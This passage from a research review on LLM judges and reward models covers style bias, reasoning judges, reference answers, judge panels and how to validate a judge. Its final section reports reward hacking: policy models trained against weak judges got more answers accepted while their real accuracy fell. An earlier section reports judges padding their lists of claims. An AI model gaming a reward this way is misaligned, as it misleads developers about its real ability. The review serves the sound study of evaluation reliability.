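| No reasoning, reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.4 |
| No reasoning, written rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| Reasoning | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8 |

Reasoning added one point on ordinary chat and 19 points on reasoning tasks, where it helped more than a reference answer from a much stronger model. On safety, a rubric worked better than reasoning, probably because the right verdict depends on a policy that the judge can't infer. With reasoning, the smallest model (0.6B parameters) improved from 52% to 70% on reasoning tasks but still scored below 50% on hard chat and safety.

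### Whether reasoning weakens the pull of style

Jayarao and colleagues also had a model lengthen the worse answer in each pair. With reasoning, the 4B judge's consistency under this change rose from 88% to 95% on reasoning tasks and from 59% to 72% on hard chat. A judge that detects more errors will change fewer verdicts even if its bias toward long answers is as strong as before, so these gains don't show that reasoning reduced the bias.

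RM-Bench can separate the two explanations because it also tests pairs with the same style. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test E-GRM, a generative reward model. E-GRM first produces several quick answers. If at least 80% agree, it keeps that answer. Otherwise it writes several full analyses, and a small scoring model picks the best. About 58% of the questions in the paper's benchmarks needed no long reasoning.

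The next table compares E-GRM with the 2024 Skywork model, which gives scores without written reasoning. The accuracy figures are averages across all four domains, and the last two columns are calculated from them using the earlier log-odds formula.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Substance signal | Style pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
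| E-GRM, 7B | 79.5% | 71.3% | 59.5% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| E-GRM, 14B | 82.9% | 77.7% | 68.5% | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The 7B version of E-GRM was slightly worse than Skywork at finding errors when style was equal, but style swayed it less than half as much. So a reasoning judge can be less swayed by style without being better at finding errors. The comparison doesn't prove that reasoning was the cause, because the two judges also differ in their training data and base models.

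Other results suggest that a judge can do well without reasoning and that reasoning doesn't guarantee reliable verdicts. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model gets 93.5% of hard pairs right without writing any analysis. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, changes in length flipped the correct verdicts of o4-mini, a reasoning model, nearly three times as often as those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Newer general models seem to resist being swayed by style on RM-Bench. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 93.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Even if it got every easy and normal pair right, it must have got at least 81% of the hard pairs right to reach that average.

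### Right verdicts with unsound analyses

If training rewards only the verdict, an analysis full of mistakes gets the same reward as a careful one that reaches the same verdict. Two papers from November 2026, by overlapping teams, measured how this affects generative reward models.

Chen and colleagues studied judges that write a list of criteria, decide which answer is better on each, and then give an overall verdict. They compared the results with people's written feedback on HelpSteer3, a general preference dataset. Training on verdicts alone raised overall verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, but lowered accuracy on the individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers conclude that the judge was choosing a winner and then filling in the criteria to match, much like the halo effect in GPT-4o's ratings.

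The STEP-GRM method adds a separate model that is given the question, the two answers and a single criterion, but not the judge's overall verdict. The judge gets an extra reward each time it agrees with this model on a criterion. If it rates its preferred answer better on every criterion, it loses credit wherever the separate model finds a tie or prefers the other answer. Training also uses good reference rubrics to teach the judge which criteria matter. Accuracy rose to 65.8% on individual criteria and 76.7% on the overall verdict.

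*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the judge first list the differences between the two answers. The judge marks each difference as material, such as a factual error, or immaterial, such as unrequested length. It then turns the material differences into criteria and judges the answers by them.

The reward for an analysis is a product:

$$R=R_{\text{verdict}}\times R_{\text{evidence}}$$

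$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. $R_{\text{evidence}}$ is the fraction of the reference reasons for the preference that the analysis found. If there are four reasons, a right verdict earns 0.75 when the analysis finds three. The reward is 0 if the analysis finds none or the verdict is wrong, even if the analysis finds all four. Each claim can match only one reason, and extra claims don't count. Without a limit on claims, the judge listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

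The table shows the results on HelpSteer3. Spurious correctness is the rate of right verdicts that the judge reached without the right evidence.

| Training | Right verdicts | Reference reasons found | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example analyses | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Then rewarding the verdict only | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Then rewarding verdict and evidence | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

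Rewarding only the verdict barely improved accuracy and doubled spurious correctness. Anyone who tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase in spurious correctness.

Results differ on whether training a judge on verdicts alone makes its verdicts less reliable when style and substance conflict. In *RIGHTDIFF*, this training raised an 8B model's RewardBench score from 84.2% to 85.4% but lowered its RM-Bench score from 73.5% to 71.8%, which would be expected if the model had learned to rely on style. In the STEP-GRM experiments, the same kind of training raised a 4B model's RM-Bench score from 72.1% to 73.2%.

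Both papers tested only Qwen3 models with 4B or 8B parameters, and both used an AI model to turn people's feedback into reference reasons. Most questions in HelpSteer3 have no answer key. In mathematics, training can also reward the judge's own solution, as S2J does.

### Research reports with a planted flaw

Research agents are AI systems that search for information, use tools and write a long report with sources. Two good reports on the same question can differ in almost everything, so there is no answer key. To test judges without one, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, took records of agents' work and had a model insert one specific flaw into each, leaving the rest unchanged. Two annotators then confirmed that the flaw was present in the altered version and absent from the original. The resulting benchmark has 140 flaws in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools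 and 200 in final reports.

The judge scored each version separately and got credit only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The table gives its success rate when it read the whole record or report.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
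| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

No judge did better than 55% in any category. Ties count as failures, so 50% isn't the guessing rate. Qwen3-32B, for example, probably gave both versions the same score in most of the reasoning cases. Some judges may also have detected a flaw but treated it as too small to change the score of a long report.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better on JudgeBench than on REFLECT, but on JudgeBench it compared two answers side by side, and one of them was wrong as a whole. On REFLECT, it had to find a single flaw in a long text without seeing the original for comparison. Checking evidence was especially hard. GPT-5.4 caught 37% of the failures to ground a step in evidence, compared with 91% of structural errors in tool use, though there were only 11 structural errors.

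Breaking the work into smaller pieces helped more consistently than reasoning did. When Gemini 3.1 Pro scored single steps instead of the whole record, its success rate on reasoning flaws rose from 24% to 55%. On final reports, scoring by section raised it from 33% to 57%. But some flaws, such as drifting off topic, were easier to notice in the whole text.

Asking judges to reason step by step helped mainly the stronger ones, and mainly when they judged final reports. The effect was mixed when they judged records of the agent's work, where a judge has to connect evidence across many steps.

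A judge's success rate was even lower when it had to score the original above four to seven flawed versions at once, and the drop was largest on records of the agent's work.

### Choices that rest on expert judgment

A careful reader can confirm a flaw in a research report, but experts often disagree about whether a research proposal is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

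Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them. Four researchers rated each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first, their preferences agreed with those of researchers outside the pair only 53% of the time, which is about chance. Agreement reached 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the revised judgments in which researchers felt strongly confident. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, each with scores from one researcher that differ by at least two points on a five-point scale.

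The 77% is therefore an estimate for unusually clear cases. It also measures agreement between people, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced useful results.

With 92 pairs, a judge that guesses would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from luck. Fable 5 does seem to benefit from reasoning, improving from 48% at the lowest effort to 60% at the highest. It improved by a similar amount when it scored one proposal at a time. None of the other four models tested at different effort levels improved in both formats.

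Part of the problem was that models judged proposals by how well they answered their motivating questions, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations still relied on that criterion 42% of the time. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, but only 18 pairs shared a question. Examples of researchers' past choices helped some models and not others. Models often drew crude rules from them, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

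All the other frontier models in the study scored within the range expected from guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the two most accurate judges in the spring 2026 JudgeBench tests. So being good at recognizing right answers evidently doesn't make a model good at predicting which research will be valued by experts.

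## Choosing a judge for reasoning tasks

The choice of judge depends on how much of the work must be judged on correctness, because recognizing right answers and predicting what people prefer are different abilities. It also depends on whether the judge can run code or see a correct answer, since a judge with either kind of help needs less ability of its own.

### Whether a good chat judge is a good correctness judge

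*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that scores the two abilities separately. The preference part contains 16,038 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena on answers from 20 models. The correctness part covers general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, programming, and instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. For each question, one model wrote 32 answers and a program marked them. The team dropped most questions that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, then drew five pairs of answers for each remaining question, with one right and one wrong answer in each pair.

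The table shows three general models as judges, each with two prompts, one from Arena-Hard and one from AlpacaEval. Only the Arena-Hard prompt tells the judge to write its own answer first.

| Judge | Prompt | Agreement with votes | Accuracy on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Arena-Hard | 67.3% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AlpacaEval | 65.3% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | Arena-Hard | 66.5% | 63% |
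| GPT-4o mini | AlpacaEval | 62.8% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Arena-Hard | 64.3% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | AlpacaEval | 65.3% | 59% |

For Claude, the Arena-Hard prompt raised agreement with voters by two points and accuracy on correctness by nine. For Llama, it lowered agreement by one point and raised accuracy by four. A developer who chose Llama's prompt by agreement with voters would therefore get the one that is worse at identifying correct answers.

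Frick and colleagues also tested which scores predict the results of training. They used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and its copy of Llama learned to favor the top-scoring answer over another of the 16. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the trained copies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes. The best copy scored 1216 on the arena's scale and the worst 1172, so the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Four of the nine copies did no better than the original model, which scored 1178.

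A reward model's agreement with human votes predicted these results best. Its accuracy in identifying correct answers also predicted them, especially in mathematics, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. The researchers reported an overall correlation of 0.77 between PPE and the outcome, but with only nine models, the 95% confidence interval for such a figure runs from about 0.2 to 0.95.

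However, the outcome was itself a vote, and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from the arena. The experiment shows how to pick a reward model for a chatbot that arena visitors will like, but not that agreement with votes is the better guide for a model meant to solve mathematics problems. When the team adjusted the arena results for style, the correctness scores predicted them as well as before but the preference scores did slightly worse, so some of the preference scores' advantage may have come from style.

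Another result may help with either purpose. On the preference part, a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy model can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak, so a developer should check the lowest score as well as the average.

### How much of the work turns on correctness

Sun and colleagues ran several 7B judges on both parts of PPE. The results for four of them show that a judge can do well on one part without doing well on the other. One of the four is a version of RM-R1 built on a model that was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

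| Judge | Correctness | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-2-7B | 58.0% | 64.8% |
| RM-R1-7B, built on a distilled reasoning model | 64.7% | 53.5% |
| RM-R1-7B, built on Qwen2.5-Instruct | 62.0% | 65.2% |
| S2J-Qwen2.5-7B | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Suppose a developer has to choose between CompassJudger-2 and the distilled RM-R1. Let $p$ be the share of comparisons that correctness should decide, with preference deciding the rest. The two judges are equally accurate when

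$$58.0\,p+64.8\,(1-p)=64.7\,p+53.5\,(1-p)$$

which gives $p=11.3/18.0\approx0.63$. RM-R1 is the better choice only if more than about 63% of comparisons turn on correctness. If nine in ten do, as they might for homework problems, RM-R1 should be right 63.6% of the time and CompassJudger-2 58.7%. If only three in ten do, CompassJudger-2 leads by 62.8% to 56.9%.

The threshold could easily be ten points higher or lower, because Sun and colleagues sampled at most 512 comparisons from each subset of a benchmark. It also gives all mistakes equal weight. For someone who considers a wrong tax calculation three times as bad as a disagreement about tone, the threshold falls to 36%.

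A developer doesn't always have to make this trade. Of the other two judges in the table, the Qwen version of RM-R1 beats CompassJudger-2 on both scores, and S2J comes close to the best on both. Training data probably explains much of the difference. When Sun and colleagues trained their judge on mathematics alone, its preference score fell from 60.4% to 54.7%. Adding questions on other subjects and human preference data raised it to 64.3% and also raised the correctness score.

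### Letting a program decide

Even S2J gets about a third of the correctness pairs wrong. When a program can check correctness, by running code on test inputs or matching short answers to a key, it is safer than an AI judge because tone and formatting can't affect the result.

Tests catch only the bugs that their inputs trigger, and a plain text comparison rejects correct answers written in a different form from the key, such as $\sqrt{2}/2$ for $1/\sqrt{2}$. A small model can recognize these equivalent answers. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to compare final answers with a key, and its judgments almost perfectly matched human labels.

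A correct answer doesn't guarantee a sound argument, though. In one kind of problem in the IneqMath benchmark, a model must find the largest constant $C$ for which an inequality such as $a+b\ge C\sqrt{ab}$ holds for all positive $a$ and $b$. Setting $a=b=1$ gives $2\ge C$, so a model can guess the right answer, 2, from one example without proving anything. On 200 Olympiad-level problems, xAI's Grok 3 mini gave the right final answer 71.5% of the time, but only 6.0% of its solutions also passed the researchers' checks on the steps. An answer key is enough when only the answer matters, but grading a proof requires a judge that can assess the steps.

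### Supplying a reference answer

If a correct answer exists but a program can't compare responses with it, the judge should see that answer. Sun and colleagues tested this on PPE's questions in general knowledge, mathematics and graduate-level science. Six 32B judges were right on 67–82% of pairs without the answer and 93–97% with it. Six 7B judges rose from 60–70% to 83–92%. Seeing the answer therefore removes most, but not all, of the difference in ability between judges. On the science questions, Qwen2.5-7B still misjudged a quarter of the pairs when shown the answer.

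*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the source of the reference matters. Analysts with degrees in finance labelled 1,200 model answers to questions on business, finance, mathematics and reasoning. The researchers then had judges pick the right answer from each pair. The table shows the judges' agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

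| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

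A judge's own answer improved its judgments when the answer was right but made them worse when it was wrong, so it can't replace an independent reference on the questions the judge gets wrong, where it needs one most. With human-written references, Llama judged almost as well on questions it had answered incorrectly as on those it had answered correctly.

Judges do worse with a wrong reference than with none. Krumdick and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.69 when judges had human-written references, 0.46 when they had no reference and 0.21 when they had a wrong one. Wrong references mainly made judges reject right answers. They are also easy to overlook. The team checked the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question gives a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). Its area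 is 3, but GPT-4 made a sign error and concluded that the area is 0 and the points lie on a line, so a judge that followed this reference would reject every correct answer.

Reference answers that GPT-4o wrote and people verified worked nearly as well as human-written ones, so an expert doesn't have to write them. Because checking a draft usually takes less work than writing a solution, verifying model-written answers is a sensible way to prepare references for a large set of questions.

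You can't detect a bad reference by measuring agreement between judges, because judges that all follow the same wrong reference would also agree more. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), references from a strong model raised the average agreement between 11 open judges from 76.6% to 81.4% and brought small judges closer to much larger ones.

Judges may also ignore a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* showed this by replacing the references. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o followed the original references 98.5% of the time, plausible replacements 77.1% of the time, and random replacements only 49.8% of the time. GPT-5 never lost more than 3 points on any of the four question sets, but worked examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem for the judges that had it. Overruling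 the reference helps when the reference is wrong but does harm when it is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, so developers whose questions concern recent facts should test for this problem.

### Splitting the judgment into separate checks

Proofs and long derivations often have no single reference answer, since many arguments can be sound. For IneqMath, Sheng and colleagues first tried one judge that checked for every kind of mistake, but it agreed poorly with human labels. They then used a separate judge for each kind of mistake, and a solution counts as correct only if it passes all five checks.

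| Check | What makes a solution fail | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The answer doesn't match the key | 100% |
| Toy cases | It draws a general conclusion from a few examples | 91% |
| Logical gaps | It skips or fails to justify a step | 96% |
| Approximation | It uses a rounded number, such as 1.414 for $\sqrt{2}$, where the proof needs the exact one | 96% |
| Calculation | It contains an arithmetic mistake | 71% |

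Splitting the work probably helps because each judge has a narrower task. Judges of research reports similarly found more flaws when they scored one section at a time. It probably also helps that one failed check is enough to reject the solution, because minor merits then can't outweigh a decisive mistake.

The calculation check was the least reliable, although it runs code. A model extracts each numerical expression from the solution and translates it into Python, which computes the result. Python does the arithmetic correctly, but the model can make mistakes when extracting or translating the expressions.

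Separate checks also make the overall verdict stricter. If five checks each wrongly rejected 3% of sound solutions, and their errors were independent, 14% of them would fail at least one check. The evidence here comes from only 80 labelled solutions to one type of problem, and the checks target mistakes that the researchers had seen in a pilot study. Someone judging physics derivations or legal arguments would need to find the common mistakes in that field and write new checks.

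### Validating a judge that has no reference

When none of these aids is available, the developer has to rely on a reference-free judge and should test it on the task itself. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared AI and human verdicts on 20 datasets and found that agreement varied widely with the task and the quality being judged. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, GPT-5.4 and human raters scored the same answers from 0 to 2. They agreed moderately on whether the source text supported an answer (a kappa of 0.40), but barely on whether the answer was correct (0.14). The judge's average score for correctness was 1.44, and the human average was 1.24.

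A validation needs a few hundred questions typical of the task, with answers that someone has verified. It then has four steps:

1. Have the judge answer the questions itself, and count unfinished attempts as wrong. If it does no better than guessing among the options, it has little basis for judging bare answers.
2. Collect several attempts at each question from one model, pair a right answer with a wrong one, and show each pair in both orders. Drop questions that the model almost never gets right, since its few right answers may be lucky guesses.
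3. Rewrite each answer in a plain and a heavily formatted style, as in RM-Bench, and check that the content survived. Then measure accuracy separately for pairs in which the wrong answer has the richer style.
4. Have the judge grade answers one at a time, and report how many wrong answers it accepts and how many right answers it rejects.

Scoring a trivial rule on the same pairs is also worthwhile. PPE includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which evidently just picks the longer answer. It scored 50% in mathematics but only 31% in code. A rule that always picked the shorter answer would therefore have scored about 69% on the coding pairs, and only one of the 15 judges in the published comparison did better than that. A judge that scores 68% on those pairs may be evaluating the programs correctly or may just be picking the shorter ones. The style swaps in the third step would help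 distinguish these two cases.

Two judges can have the same accuracy even if one accepts far more wrong answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports how a judge with access to official answers graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. Human raters marked 72% of the answers as right. The judge agreed with the raters on 88.3% of all answers, wrongly rejected 10.8%, and wrongly accepted 0.9%. It therefore rejected 15% of the right answers and accepted 3% of the wrong ones. If it had instead wrongly accepted 10.8% of all answers and wrongly rejected 0.9%, its accuracy would still be 88.3%, but it would have accepted 39% of the wrong answers, making it a much worse judge for a system that gives legal information.

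Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, measure the two error rates on a small set of answers with human labels, then use them to correct for the judge's mistakes on a much larger set. $R_{\text{wrong}}$ and $R_{\text{right}}$ are again the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects. If it rejects a share $f$ of all answers, then

$$\text{true failure rate}=\frac{f-R_{\text{right}}}{R_{\text{wrong}}-R_{\text{right}}}$$

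For the legal judge, $R_{\text{wrong}}$ is 0.97 and $R_{\text{right}}$ is 0.15. If it rejected 30% of another model's answers, that model's estimated failure rate would be (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.97 − 0.15), or about 18%. This assumes the judge's error rates stay the same, but they may change if that model makes subtler mistakes.

The correction saves less human work than it might seem, because the judge's error rates are estimated from human labels. Suppose people label 100 of GPT-4o's answers, 72 right and 28 wrong, and the legal judge grades 10,000 more. The corrected failure rate would have a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, compared with 9 points from the 100 human labels alone. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from measuring wrongful rejections on only 72 right answers, so more verdicts from the judge would barely help. Feng and colleagues account for this uncertainty in their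 test and show that human labels alone work better when the judge is poor enough. The correction also applies only to the overall rate and doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong.

### Why a panel of judges helps less than its size suggests

Taking a majority vote among several judges works better than relying on one if the judges make different mistakes. For example, if three judges were each right 92% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 98% of the time.

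In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. The three judges averaged 92% accuracy, but their majority vote was right only 93.3% of the time. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

The researchers summarize such overlap by the correlation between judges' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. For $n$ judges with an average correlation of $\rho$, they calculate an effective number of judges:

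$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With three Gemini models added to the panel, the six judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.44, so the panel provided about as much evidence as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.44) = 1.9 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies made no difference, since errors correlated at 0.42 between companies and at 0.40 among the Gemini models.

Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels in the benchmark, since every good judge will appear to make the same mistake on a mislabeled pair. If 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made real errors on 5% of pairs, the measured correlation would still be about 0.33, but the majority vote would match about 96% of the labels. The actual vote matched 93.3%, so the judges probably share some real errors as well.

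Adding weaker judges makes a panel more diverse but not necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to the six frontier judges, the effective number, which describes how much independent evidence a panel provides, rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of the vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three-judge panel of GPT, Claude and Grok did better. On a second set of pairs, about safety, that panel's vote was right 68.0% of the time, while its members averaged 71%. The researchers warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate the vote will be. The only way to tell whether another judge is worth its cost is to test it on a labelled sample.

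Counting every vote as separate evidence can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. With ten open judges and samples of 100 pairs, a test that counted all 1,000 votes separately found a significant difference in up to 28% of samples where a test that counted each pair once did not. On mathematics, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

### What training against a weak judge does

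*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured how a judge's mistakes affect the model trained on its scores. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems, using scores from a judge that had no reference answers. The judge read each problem and solution, and the reward depended on how strongly it favored "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. The models being trained never saw the answer key during this training. Wang used the key to track their real accuracy on 200 separate problems.

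The next table shows results for the 0.5B policy model after 150 training steps. Discrimination, measured before training, is the probability that the judge scored a right answer above a wrong one.

| Judge | Discrimination | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
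| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Every judge accepted more answers after training, but the policy model didn't become more accurate under any of them. Under the three weakest judges, it lost most of its initial ability. This happens because a judge accepts some wrong answers from the start, and training makes similar answers more common, even if the model has no intent to deceive.

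Judges can accept obvious mistakes. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5B policy model worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The Qwen2.5 7B judge, the best in the study, accepted the answer with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

To check whether the training recipe was at fault, Wang repeated it with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5B model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, whereas it had stayed flat or fallen with the judges. The 0.5B model showed no clear improvement, but its accuracy held steady at 32%. The judges therefore don't fully explain why the 0.5B model failed to improve, but they did cause the large losses in the table.

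Using a judge much larger than the policy model did not prevent the problem. The Qwen2.5 3B judge was six times the size of the 0.5B policy model, but after about 26 training steps it accepted half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. The 7B judge was only five times the size of the 1.5B policy model, but took about 90 steps to reach that point. Across the study's 12 combinations of judge and policy model, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. That is too few combinations to rule out an effect of relative size, and all the models were small. A judge that misses almost no errors at the start would give the policy model much less to exploit.

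Something similar can happen without training, when a developer uses a judge to pick the best of many answers. On PPE's coding questions, many reward models chose worse programs once the number of candidates passed a certain point, because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong program that the reward model scores highly.

An acceptance rate measured before training therefore goes out of date during training. The 7B judge accepted 16% of the 0.5B model's wrong answers at first, and 47% between steps 101 and 150. A developer who trains against a judge needs to repeat the validation on fresh answers during training, and to keep a held-out set of questions with known answers. In Wang's study, 200 such questions were enough to show that accuracy was falling while the judge's scores rose.
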